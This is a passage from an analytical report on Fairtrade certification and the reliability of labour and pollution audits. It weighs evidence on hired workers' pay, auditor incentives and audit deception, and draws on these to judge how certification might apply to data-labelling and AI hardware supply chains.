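Each box from the plantation carries the packing date and codes for the packing station and the plantation. If an importer finds a problem, it can trace the fruit to the people who grew and packed it. Most Fairtrade products must be kept separate from uncertified ones, but Fairtrade allows mass balance for cocoa, cane sugar, fruit juice, tea, and some cotton and gold. Under this accounting rule, companies can mix certified and uncertified material as long as they sell no more as certified than they bought as certified.

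Suppose a tea company buys 10 tonnes of black tea from a Fairtrade estate and 90 tonnes of similar tea from uncertified estates. It blends all 100 tonnes and, ignoring losses, may sell 10 tonnes with the Fairtrade label. If the blend is even, each labelled packet contains 10% Fairtrade tea. The other nine tonnes of Fairtrade tea go into unlabelled packets.

The workers on the Fairtrade estate lose nothing, because the company paid the Premium on all 10 tonnes. But a shopper can no longer tell from the label who picked the tea in the packet. Most of it came from workers whose conditions FLOCERT never checked, and some of them may have been underpaid. With cocoa and sugar, a group of sites can even share one balance, so the certified beans don't have to reach the factory that makes the labelled chocolate.

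Mass balance can therefore support a claim that a company bought a certain amount from certified producers, but not a claim that nobody was abused in making a particular product. People who ask about coltan from Rubaya want to know whether a particular server contains metal from mines under M23's control, which mass balance can't show either.

### Where auditors cannot go

Before an auditor travels to a dangerous area, FLOCERT assesses the risk, starting from the British Foreign Office's warnings. If it finds a severe risk to the auditor, it does not authorise the trip. The next step depends on whether the producer already has a certificate.

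If an auditor cannot visit a new applicant, FLOCERT has to reject the application, because the first audit must include a visit. A certified producer can have remote audits instead, for at most three consecutive years. If an auditor still cannot visit after that, FLOCERT cancels the contract and withdraws the certificate, even if the producer has done nothing wrong.

The limit makes sense because a remote audit depends heavily on the producer's help. The producer supplies the documents and the internet connection, and agrees with the auditor on someone at the site to help with interviews and video tours. An auditor on a video call can't easily tell who else is in the room.

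Under these rules, a mine at Rubaya could not get a first certificate while travel there remained too dangerous, even if Fairtrade had a standard for coltan. This keeps Fairtrade from certifying a place that no auditor has seen, but it leaves out some of the workers in the greatest danger.

### How independent is FLOCERT?

FLOCERT is accredited under ISO 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, which means an outside organisation has assessed how it works. Its parent, Fairtrade International, writes the rules that FLOCERT enforces, so an auditor cannot change a requirement to let a client pass. This separation is limited because both organisations need companies to keep using the label.

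The more obvious weakness is that the plantation pays the body that inspects it. FLOCERT keeps the year's fee whatever the auditor finds, but it loses later fees if the plantation leaves. However, a plantation that wants Fairtrade certification cannot choose a more lenient auditor, because only FLOCERT certifies plantations for Fairtrade. The plantation could leave for another label, but its €2,810 a year gives it little power over FLOCERT. The commercial pressure is probably weaker than where a factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

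### What the method relies on

All of these procedures assume a certain kind of workplace and product. Four conditions matter most:

- **A fixed site.** The auditor needs a place to visit where the work happens, and has to be able to return without warning. If the work can move elsewhere for the day, an unannounced visit proves little.
- **A stable workforce.** FLOCERT can take nine months to settle one audit's findings, and the next full audit may be three years away. Workers have to stay long enough to elect a committee, vote on the Premium, and be there when the employer corrects what they complained about.
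- **A traceable product.** Someone has to be able to follow the goods back to the inspected workplace, as the codes on a banana box allow. With mass balance, records of quantities replace that link, and the claim on the label becomes weaker.
- **A price to add a premium to.** Bananas sell by the box, so Fairtrade International can set a Premium of $1 a box and FLOCERT can check it against invoices. Without a standard unit of sale, and a buyer who has to pay extra for each one, an audit can still find bad conditions, but it brings workers no Premium.

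## Has Fairtrade raised the pay of hired workers?

Research so far suggests that Fairtrade has mostly not raised the pay of hired workers. The clearest gains have gone to farm owners and employees of certified cooperatives. The much larger group of workers who pick coffee or harvest cocoa on small farms seem to have gained little or nothing. There is less evidence about plantations like the banana company in Nicaragua.

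Fairtrade's effect on pay is hard to measure partly because certificates are not assigned at random, unlike the factory jobs that Blattman and Dercon assigned by lottery in Ethiopia. Certified farms may pay more only because good employers were keener to apply, or less only because struggling farms applied to get help.

### Owners and pickers in Costa Rica

The most careful study comes from Costa Rica, where mills must report their coffee sales to a national institute. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) followed the country's 329 coffee mills from 1999 to 2014, only 24 of which ever held a Fairtrade certificate. It compared each mill's results before and after certification, allowing for whatever affected every mill in a given year. It also made use of the fact that the Fairtrade Minimum Price helps a mill only when the market price is lower. If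 the certificate itself was raising earnings, certified mills should have gained an advantage over other mills when the market price fell below the minimum and lost it when the price recovered.

When the market price was below the Fairtrade minimum, certified mills sold at higher prices and took in more money. They were also about five percentage points less likely to close in any given year.

To see who received the money, the researchers used household survey data from 2001 to 2009. For each canton (a Costa Rican district), they calculated the share of coffee exports that came from certified mills, then checked whether local incomes rose with that share. The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of going from no certified exports to the average share of about 9%.

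| Group | Share of people working in coffee | Average income per year | Estimated effect on income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled growers, mainly farm owners | 33% | $2,432 | +2.2% |
| Pickers and farm labourers | 61% | $1,592 | −1.1% (too small to tell from zero) |
| Traders, hauliers and others off the farm | 6% | $4,047 | −2.6% |

Fairtrade moved some money from traders to farm owners who earned much less, which is one of its aims. The pickers, who earned least, got none of it. The estimate for pickers is precise enough that a gain as large as the farm owners' is unlikely. It also covers years that should have favoured Fairtrade, because the market price was below the Fairtrade minimum almost continuously until early 2008.

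Each July, the survey recorded what people had earned in the past month, but the coffee harvest runs from December to April. If certified farms paid better rates for picking, the survey could easily have missed the difference.

But smaller studies that Dragusanu and colleagues cite also found that hired workers gained little. In Oaxaca, Mexico, a comparison of just 51 farms found that farmers with Fairtrade certification got 130% more for their coffee than conventional farmers, but their workers' wages were only 7% higher. Researchers who interviewed 64 hired workers in Nicaragua found that farmers were getting higher prices while their workers still earned the minimum wage.

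A coffee cooperative's members are the farm owners, so they receive the higher price and vote on how to spend the Premium. The pickers they hire get a share only if the owners decide to give them one.

### How new members use up the gain

Even the owners gained much less than the difference between the Fairtrade price and the market price. For every 10 cents of that difference, the average price certified mills received rose by only 1.1 cents. Taken at face value, this means mills sold about 11% of their eligible coffee as Fairtrade and the rest at ordinary prices. The researchers also interviewed four cooperatives, which reported shares of 10%, 40%, 53% and 80%, so the true average may be higher.

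De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015) found a similar gap in the 1997 to 2009 records of an association of Guatemalan coffee cooperatives. According to Dragusanu and colleagues, certified farmers there could in principle have earned about 60 cents a pound extra between 2001 and 2004 but received about 10 cents. Over the whole period, they received an average of 4.4 cents.

Their explanation is free entry. Any group of growers that meets the standard can join, and groups keep joining for as long as it pays. New members don't increase demand for labelled coffee, so each group's share of the labelled sales shrinks.

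Suppose shoppers buy 1 million pounds of labelled coffee a year, and growers get 40 cents a pound more than usual for it. Suppose also that certification, including fees, paperwork and changes to farming, costs 4 cents for every pound that certified growers produce, whether or not they sell it with the label.

| Certified coffee grown (pounds) | Share sold with the label | Extra income per pound grown | Left after certification costs |
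|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 40 cents | 36 cents |
| 2 million | 50% | 20 cents | 16 cents |
| 5 million | 20% | 8 cents | 4 cents |
| 10 million | 10% | 4 cents | nothing |

Growers have a reason to keep joining until the last row, where they spend as much to stay certified as buyers pay them extra, $400,000 a year. No one has cheated, and every certificate may be accurate, but the growers are no better off than before and have nothing extra to pass on to their pickers.

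Costa Rica was some way from that point. Certification there cost about $2 per farmer per year, while Dragusanu and colleagues estimated the gain from the Minimum Price at $45 or more. The $2 leaves out some costs. For example, many cooperatives run farm shops and had to stop selling certain pesticides.

A certification scheme can protect its members' gains by closing to new members, as Fairtrade International did for banana producers in 2024. This helps workers at plantations that are already certified but hurts workers at those left out. A data labelling scheme would face the same choice if outsourcing firms could get certified faster than AI developers placed orders on certified terms.

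### Wage workers in Ethiopia and Uganda

The findings that most damaged Fairtrade's reputation came from a four-year, British government-funded project at SOAS University of London. In *Fairtrade, Employment and Poverty Reduction in Ethiopia and Uganda*, Cramer, Johnston and colleagues (2014) studied farm wage workers, whom most earlier research had ignored. They chose twelve sites, three for each crop in each country. For Ethiopian coffee, one site had a well-established Fairtrade cooperative at its centre, another had similar small farms but no certification, and the third had both small farms and several large uncertified ones.

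Official population lists tend to leave out casual workers and migrants, so the researchers recorded the location of every dwelling in the areas they had picked, asked 4,743 people a few questions, and drew a random sample from them. They then interviewed 1,700 people at length, always away from the workplace, so that employers could not choose who spoke or listen in.

The table compares manual workers on the same crop in areas with and without a Fairtrade producer organisation.

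| Crop | Workers in wage comparison | Women's daily wage in Fairtrade areas, as a share of that elsewhere | Daily wage of all workers, on the same basis | Days of paid work in a year, Fairtrade areas and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, Ethiopia | 433 | 71% | 67% | 42 and 61 |
| Flowers, Ethiopia | 225 | 71% | 67% | 199 and 243 |
| Coffee, Uganda | 282 | 85% | 99% | 68 and 91 |
| Tea, Uganda | 206 | 71% | 74% | Under 100 on small farms, nearly 200 on a large uncertified estate |

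In Ethiopian coffee, workers in the Fairtrade area earned about two-thirds of the daily wage paid elsewhere and worked about two-thirds as many days, which comes to less than half the yearly earnings. More than 30% of them earned less than 60% of the median wage, compared with under 5% elsewhere.

Fairtrade International (2014) objected that the researchers had compared small farms with large plantations, which can afford to treat workers better. The objection has some merit for working conditions. In Ugandan coffee, 7% of workers in the Fairtrade area got paid for overtime, compared with 94% in the areas without certification. But most of that gap came from large farms, and nobody on small uncertified farms got overtime pay. Workers in the Fairtrade area were also more likely than those on small uncertified farms to get free meals (28% against 14%), though less likely to have clean toilets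 (20% against 36%).

On wages, the objection is much weaker. The team replied in *Fairtrade and Labour Markets in Ethiopia and Uganda* that pay was lower in Fairtrade areas even after they allowed for farm size and workers' sex, education and experience. The remaining gap was 20–28% for coffee in the two countries and around 40% for Ugandan tea. In Uganda, small uncertified coffee farms around Masaka paid much more than most small farms in the Fairtrade area.

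The Center for Global Development's *Million Dollar Question* (2014) makes the more serious criticism that certification varied only between sites, not within them. The Ethiopian comparison included 433 coffee workers, but they came from three places, only one of which had Fairtrade. If that place had poorer roads, worse soil or more people looking for work, wages would have been lower there even without Fairtrade, and interviewing more people in the same three places wouldn't have separated these effects. The researchers also had no wage data from before the cooperatives joined Fairtrade.

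Cooperatives in Costa Rica told Dragusanu and colleagues that producers often turned to Fairtrade because they were having trouble selling their coffee. If the same was true in Ethiopia, wages may already have been low before certification. Cramer and colleagues accepted that they could not show that Fairtrade had lowered anyone's pay.

Their study is better evidence on whether buyers can use a certificate to identify well-paid workers than on whether Fairtrade changed pay. What caused the low wages doesn't matter for the buyer's question. In the Ethiopian areas studied, a shopper who chose Fairtrade coffee hoping to buy from better-paid pickers would, on average, have bought from worse-paid ones. An AI developer choosing between outsourcing firms would likewise want to know whether a label for data work identifies those that pay better.

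The Fairtrade Foundation, the movement's British arm, also objected that the researchers never measured how much each cooperative sold on Fairtrade terms or how much Premium it received, according to Foodservice Footprint's *SOAS report claims Fairtrade fails the poorest workers in Ethiopia and Uganda*. The objection is reasonable, since a cooperative that sold little with the label would have had little to share. Low Fairtrade sales could explain why workers didn't benefit, but the objection provides no evidence that they did.

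Some of the Premium paid for useful things that were out of reach for the poorest workers. At one Ugandan tea cooperative, it helped fund a clinic that was free only for the tea factory's permanent staff. Cramer and colleagues met a man with one leg who lived close to the factory, where his father had once been a temporary worker. He couldn't afford the clinic's fees, so he travelled more than five kilometres to a free government clinic instead.

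### Two kinds of worker in Ivorian cocoa

Fairtrade's rules for small farmers were based on the assumption that families do nearly all the work themselves. *Effects Of Fairtrade On The Livelihoods Of Poor Rural Workers* (Meemken, Sellare and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens to the people those families hire in Côte d'Ivoire. It draws on a survey of 50 cocoa cooperatives, half of them certified, and interviews with 250 cooperative employees, 500 member farmers and 250 labourers who worked for those farmers.

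Cooperative employees were better paid at certified cooperatives than at uncertified ones, and the farmers benefited too. But Meemken said in a University of Göttingen statement that the data showed no effect on the livelihoods of farm labourers.

Meemken and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to monitoring. Auditors regularly check labour standards at a cooperative's offices and warehouses, but rarely on its members' farms, because inspecting thousands of small farms is difficult and expensive. In *Does Fairtrade benefit farmers and rural labourers in Africa?* (2019), the same team called for clearer standards for farm labourers and better monitoring.

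Checking on labourers may cost less than it sounds, because an auditor could interview a random sample of them, as the SOAS team did, instead of visiting every farm. Cramer told the reporter Imogen Mathers that researchers can now easily reach workers without going through employers, since many workers have their own mobile phones. However, his team needed more than 1,000 working days to do this research at twelve sites.

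Fairtrade has since tightened its rules a little. SOAS University of London's *Agricultural Certification Schemes in Developing Countries* reports that Fairtrade threatened the Ethiopia and Uganda researchers with legal action, then withdrew the threat and began to use their findings. When Fairtrade consulted its members in 2018 about protecting farm labourers, many of its members, most of whom were farmers who might employ such labourers, resisted. The revised 2019 standard requires monitoring of working conditions on farms with at least ten workers. Cramer and colleagues had generally counted a farm as small if it employed fewer than ten, so many of the farms that worried them would still be exempt.

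The evidence on other farm labels isn't much more encouraging. Oya, Schaefer and Skalidou (2018) reviewed 43 quantitative evaluations of agricultural certification schemes and 136 qualitative studies. According to a summary by SOAS University of London, certified farmers got slightly higher prices and earned slightly more from their crops, but their total household income did not rise. Wages were slightly lower under certification. The evidence on each outcome was limited and results varied widely, so the wage finding is better read as showing no visible benefit than as proof of harm. Oya also worked on the Ethiopia and Uganda study, so the review isn't entirely independent of it.

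### From cotton to T-shirts

Clothing goes through many more steps than coffee, which needs only a few between the farm and the exporter. In 2016, Fairtrade International launched its Textile Standard to cover the whole clothing supply chain, including spinning, dyeing and sewing. This was ambitious, because one dye works that refused an audit could hold up every company after it.

Fairtrade International has stopped certifying the whole textile chain. Under a revised standard, which has applied since 1 September 2026, it certifies only factories that cut, sew and finish garments. Fairtrade International (2026) said that most textile workers work at this stage and that it wanted the standard to be practical enough for more companies to use. The second reason suggests that few had managed to use the old standard, but Fairtrade International did not say how many factories had ever been certified.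 Some requirements still cover subcontractors and suppliers, but spinning mills and dye works no longer get their own certificates.

Under the revision, each brand must now help the factory deal with workers' complaints. Brands must also pay a "living wage differential", a contribution towards the gap between what workers earn and a living wage. The factory has to distribute this money to workers from its first year of certification. It also has to pay at least a base wage and raise wages over time.

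How much workers gain will depend on how much of the factory's output goes to brands that pay towards a living wage. Suppose sewing workers earn $240 a month and a living wage is $300. If one Fairtrade brand buys a fifth of the factory's clothes and pays a fifth of the $60 gap, each worker gets $12 more a month. The other $48 would have to come from the factory or from its other customers, which have not promised to contribute.

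For AI hardware, certifying only the last stage would leave out the miners at Rubaya.

### Does it help to be inspected?

In Côte d'Ivoire, the hired workers who gained were the cooperatives' employees, whose workplaces auditors regularly checked. The inspections may explain the gains, but so may the Fairtrade Premium, which is paid to certified cooperatives. Meemken and colleagues found that certification helped cooperatives offer their members more services, which created more and better-paid jobs. Farm labourers had much less contact with auditors and were also further removed from the Premium, so the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

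Flower farms offer a partial test, because the people who cut and pack the flowers work directly for the certified company. Fairtrade International cites independent research on tea and flowers in East Africa that found workers had better access to sick leave, proper contracts and overtime pay. These are real benefits, but they don't include a higher basic wage.

On the one certified flower farm in the Ethiopian study, only 7% of workers had sick leave and 4% had paid medical care, compared with 62% and 53% on the uncertified farms. About 10% belonged to a union, while on some of the other farms more than half did.

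That farm left Fairtrade in 2011, shortly after the researchers' visit, and one of the better-paying "uncertified" farms joined in 2012. Fairtrade's supporters presented this as a flaw in the study. However, the first farm was a poor employer while it was still certified, and the second seems to have treated its workers well before it joined. So few farms are weak evidence about Fairtrade flowers in general, but they are enough to show that direct inspection doesn't guarantee decent conditions.

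The new Textile Standard is more promising for hired workers because it requires auditors to visit the factory and buyers to contribute to wages. It has been in force for only three months, so it is too early to know whether pay has risen. A similar scheme for data labelling would be most likely to help annotators on the payroll of an outsourcing firm like Sama, where an auditor could compare the client's payment with the payslips. Annotators who work from home through a subcontractor would be in much the same position as the labourers on Ivorian cocoa farms.

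## How often do audits miss abuse, and why?

Regular inspection may have helped the employees of Ivorian cocoa cooperatives, but inspection only works if auditors find abuse and report it. Nobody knows how often they fail to do so, because measuring that would require rechecking a random sample of audited workplaces more thoroughly, and researchers have mostly had to work from the auditors' own records.

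Those records, and interviews with auditors and workers, suggest that audits often fail to report abuse. Sometimes the auditor never sees the abuse because managers hide it or workers are afraid to talk. Sometimes the auditor sees it but leaves it out of the report to please the client. Surprise visits don't prevent these deliberate omissions, and managers can still deceive an honest auditor.

### Ali Enterprises

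On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* summarises a federal report on the fire, which found that the factory had grids on the windows, two permanently locked exits on the second floor and no fire alarms. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

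Several organisations stood between the factory and Social Accountability International (SAI), the non-profit that created the SA8000 standard. A related body, SAAS, accredits the companies that certify factories against the standard. One of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate without visiting the factory. It had subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, a company that SAAS had not accredited.

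Survivors said managers had made them lie to auditors by threatening to fire them. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days when auditors came.

RINA (2018) replied that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions seemed to have changed afterwards. It said it could not release the audit report for legal reasons. SAI and SAAS said RINA was "solely responsible" for the decision. They opened an investigation, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Q & A*, and later banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan. The German retailer KiK, which bought most of the factory's clothes, had commissioned its own audits. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says an independent company audited the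 factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained.

RINA's account could be partly true, since a manager can lock a door in seconds. If Ahmed is right, the factory may even have looked safe on the day of the audit because managers had prepared it. But some of the faults are hard to explain as recent changes. About 1,300 people were in the building when the fire started, but the owners had registered only 268 workers with the social security institution. An auditor could have noticed that by comparing the register with a headcount. Without the audit report, outsiders can't tell whether RI&CA missed the problem or recorded it and passed the factory anyway.

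Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quotes a former head of the local industrial estate who blamed sabotage. Even if sabotage started the fire, it would not explain why so many workers couldn't get out.

### When the client wants a pass

Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current and former auditors, most with more than a decade of experience, for *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022). The owner of an auditing company said that suppliers ask several companies whether their auditors are "strict or flexible", and hint that a flexible one could get 50 or 100 more audits. Price competition has a similar effect. If one company offers a half-day audit and another wants three days, the supplier has a strong incentive to choose the shorter one.

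Buyers can also put pressure on auditors. An auditor in Myanmar submitted more than 20 findings about a factory, and her supervisor cut them to nine because the Japanese brand that had ordered the audit wanted the factory to pass. In another audit that a brand paid for, an auditor found that a factory in Thailand was testing workers for pregnancy, and the lead auditor told him to put this in an email and keep it out of the report. Several auditors said the pressure was worse when the supplier chose and paid them.

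These stories help explain how auditors leave things out, but not how often. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries that one large auditing company conducted between 2004 and 2009. They compared each factory's audits with one another so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results. The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

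### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives concerns pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 plants, while the rest kept the usual system.

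The last two rows of the table follow from the study's averages across eight pollutants.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about $480 | A central fund, about $900 |
| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | Engineering colleges rechecked 20% of readings without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay of $700 to $1,050 depending on how well readings matched the rechecks |
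| Readings over the legal limit, according to rechecks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported about a third as many breaches as the rechecks found, compared with about 85% as many under the reformed system. False reports of compliance fell by about 80% on Duflo and colleagues' measure.

The false reports look deliberate. Under the usual system, 73% of the soot and dust readings that auditors reported were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The average fee also seems too low to pay for proper measurement, which cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably made up their readings. Several auditing companies worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so their honesty evidently depended on who hired them and whether anyone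 checked their work.

Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly at the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. For instance, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the results, and rechecks would do little if the plant could keep hiring the most lenient auditor.

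Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Their finding about incentives probably does apply to labour audits, since a factory that hires its own labour auditor creates the same conflict of interest. But a second team can sample the same chimney's smoke ten days later, whereas a second team of labour auditors may hear the same answers from workers who have been coached or threatened. Applied to labour audits, the Gujarat reforms would probably improve reporting on blocked exits and underpaid overtime more than on sexual harassment.

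The effect in Gujarat was also far larger than the 8% that Short and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different things. One likely reason is that suppliers in Short's study had less chance to look for a lenient auditor, because buyers nearly always decided which factories the auditing company would visit. This suggests that who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays for the audit.

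### Who does the audit

Short and colleagues also found differences between audit teams. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, perhaps because returning auditors look for the same problems again or become friendly with the managers. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories were women and that they spoke more openly to other women.

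Training in practical skills, such as spotting a manipulated payroll, helped too. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses reported about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

No one rechecked these audits, so the study measures only the violations that auditors recorded. Most of the differences are also small compared with the average of 6.5 violations. Choosing better audit teams is worthwhile, but it would not have made Ali Enterprises safe.

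Factories also got better results with each audit. Auditors listed nearly one fewer violation in the second audit than in the first, and about 1.3 fewer in the third than in the second. Some of that is surely real improvement, but managers also learn what auditors look for.

### What managers hide

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, and his team persuaded clothing companies and suppliers to share their audit data in confidence. According to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, about 45% of the 40,458 audits they examined relied on false or unreliable information. The share was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, so it was at most about three in ten across the other 11 countries.

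The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. So the false information usually made employers look better, as one would expect if managers supplied it. But an audit based on unreliable records doesn't necessarily miss abuse. Some of those factories may have had nothing serious to hide, and some auditors may have noticed the false records.

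Some factories pay for help deceiving auditors. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of Kuruvilla's 2021 book describes a trade in audit coaching in China. An auditor told Human Rights Watch that consultants there and elsewhere rewrite records, coach workers on their answers and have doors unlocked for the day of the audit. Another described factories in Pakistan that keep two sets of books for retirement benefits. In Myanmar and Thailand, an auditor who suspected that workers had rehearsed their answers would ask whether they had visited the pagoda on Sunday, since anyone working that day could not have gone.

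Managers can also move the work to a site that auditors don't see. ISHN's *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits* describes clean "trophy factories" in China that suppliers show to auditors, while "shadow factories" nearby do the actual production. An auditor could report accurately on the trophy factory and learn nothing useful about the people who made the goods.

Sometimes the employer doesn't know about the abuse either. Transparentem's *Audit Deception* points out that recruiters may hide abusive practices from the factories they recruit for. If a recruiter has charged a migrant worker thousands of dollars for a job, the factory's payroll won't show it. An auditor told Human Rights Watch that one supplier in Thailand used 21 labour brokers. A small team could not investigate all of them in a day or two.

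Advance notice makes most of these tricks easier. FLOCERT announces the audits that grant or renew a certificate. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examined 40 standard-setting schemes, including Fairtrade International and SAI, that companies run jointly with other groups, and found that most did not require any unannounced audits.

Surprise visits may help less than critics assume. Short and colleagues found that unannounced audits listed only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A surprise visit can catch a locked exit or a missing fire extinguisher, but it is much less useful when managers keep false books all year or workers know that people who complain are punished.

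### Why workers keep quiet

Sexual harassment leaves few documents, so an auditor usually learns of it only if someone speaks up. Human Rights Watch compares audits by ELEVATE, a large auditing company, with ELEVATE's own surveys of workers. In India, 28% of workers surveyed reported sexual harassment, while only 0.8% of audits recorded any inhumane treatment, a broader category. These figures don't give a miss rate, because one counts workers and the other counts audits. But if 28% of workers have been harassed, auditors must be missing it in many factories. ELEVATE acknowledges that social audits are not designed to detect harassment or forced labour.

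Another set of audits has the same gap. ISEAL's *Good intentions are not enough* reports that only 935 (0.4%) of the 235,000 breaches auditors identified over three years were specific to gender.

Some managers tell workers that they will lose their jobs if an audit goes badly, and they may be right, since buyers can cancel orders. One woman who was being harassed told Human Rights Watch, "we don't want our courage to ruin other workers' lives". She wanted the harassers to stop or leave, but she had good reason to fear that the factory would close if she told an auditor.

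According to Mexico Solidarity, the anthropologist James Daria found similar fears when he interviewed more than 200 workers from over a dozen farms in San Quintín, in the Mexican state of Baja California. *Certified Exploitation* (Daria and Canning, 2023) examines farms there that sell berries and vegetables with labels from two produce certifiers, the Equitable Food Initiative and Fair Trade USA, which is separate from Fairtrade International. In *Why Fair Trade Produce Labels Are Bogus*, published by Labor Notes, Daria and Canning report that workers described widespread wage theft, sexual harassment and retaliation and, in the worst cases, forced labour. Their evidence of forced labour concerns migrant workers on a strawberry farm that both schemes had certified.

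Certified farms set up committees of workers and managers, meant to give workers a say. According to Truthdig's *Why Fair Trade Labels Are Nonsense*, workers compared these committees to company unions, which serve the employer. Someone with a complaint about a supervisor may not want to raise it in a meeting with management. Daria and Canning add that workers got no training in their rights under the law or the certification standards, and many may therefore not have known they had a breach to report.

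Neither author is neutral. Canning works for a network that promotes a rival model, in which workers help enforce legally binding standards, and Daria has been involved in farm labour organising. The workers weren't a random sample, so we can't use their accounts to estimate what share of certified farms are abusive. But the accounts are strong evidence that serious abuse can persist on a certified farm, and that workers will describe it to someone they trust.

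Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) argues from three case studies that auditing companies miss abuse and also actively undermine workers. Three cases can show that this happens, but not that it is typical.

In some places, workers cannot speak honestly to auditors. Human Rights Watch's *Social audit reforms and labor rights ruse* (2020) reports that five international auditing companies refused to inspect workplaces in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state represses Uyghurs and other Muslims. This was sensible, because a certificate based on interviews there would have been worse than no certificate.

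### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 workplaces have serious abuse and that auditors never accuse a workplace wrongly, so the other 70 all pass. The table shows what a pass would mean if audits detected none, 40% or 80% of the abusive workplaces.

| Abusive workplaces detected | Abusive workplaces that pass | All workplaces that pass | Chance of abuse at a workplace that passed |
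|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| 40% | 18 | 88 | 20% |
| 80% | 6 | 76 | 8% |

More generally, if a share *p* of workplaces are abusive and the audit detects a share *d* of those, the chance that a workplace is abusive after passing is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With 40% detection, a clean audit lowers a buyer's chance of buying from an abusive workplace from 30% to about 20%, a much smaller reduction than a label on the product would suggest.

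Both detection rates are plausible. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported about a third of breaches under the usual system and about 85% under the reformed one. Labour auditors might do better on fire exits and much worse on harassment.

The result also depends on how common abuse is. If 60 of the 100 workplaces were abusive, an audit that detected 40% of those would pass the other 36 along with the 40 decent workplaces, so a workplace that passed would have a 47% chance of being abusive. A certificate is therefore weaker evidence of decent conditions in a region or trade where abuse is common, which is where buyers most want reassurance.

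A second audit helps only if it can find what the first one missed. In the original example, if each audit had an independent 40% chance of detecting abuse, about 11 of the 30 abusive workplaces would pass both, and the chance of abuse at a workplace that passed both would fall to 13%. But if both teams interviewed the same coached workers and read the same false payroll records, the second might miss everything the first did, and the chance would stay at 20%.

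### What would make audits more reliable

The evidence supports five changes, although it is much stronger for the first three:

1. A body other than the audited company assigns the auditor, at random, from a qualified pool. The company then can't shop around for leniency, and auditors gain nothing from a reputation for it.
2. A common fund pays the auditor a fixed fee that covers the full cost of the work. Employers or buyers can contribute to the fund, as long as no one can withhold the fee because of a bad report.
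3. A second team rechecks a random share of audits without notice, and auditors' pay or future work depends on how well the results match. The second team should use different methods where it can, such as a confidential survey, so that the same coaching doesn't fool both.
4. Auditors interview workers away from the workplace, with women on the team and enough time to earn people's trust. No experiment has tested this for labour audits, but experienced auditors recommend it. In a 2020 survey that Human Rights Watch cites, only 10% of 250 fashion brands said that their audits included off-site interviews.
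5. The scheme publishes audit reports, with workers' names removed, and lists the companies it has suspended. Workers and unions could then correct mistakes, and researchers could see which auditors never find anything.

The Gujarat experiment tested random assignment, central payment and rechecks only in combination, so a scheme that adopted just one of them could not count on the same result.

Publishing audit reports would also show how little assurance some of them give. Reports in the widely used Sedex format carry a disclaimer that they do not confirm compliance with any law or industry standard, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. Only half of the compliance-monitoring schemes that MSI Integrity reviewed published monitoring reports online. MSI Integrity concluded that such schemes cannot protect human rights and that governments need to regulate, but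 Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* argued that it was too soon to abandon them.

Thorough investigations are expensive. One auditor told Human Rights Watch that an investigation of an Asian manufacturer, including dormitory visits and off-site interviews, took 100 staff days and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. A standard audit lasts a few days, and one large supplier's factories paid $645 to $3,700 per audit.

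Even a perfect audit doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, unlike a binding agreement such as the Bangladesh Accord. When Transparentem found that migrants at eight Malaysian clothing factories were at risk of forced labour, partly because of recruitment fees, it contacted 46 brands that bought from the factories. Thirty-four agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight contributed money to repay the workers.

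## How are data-labelling companies certified today, and what have assessors found?

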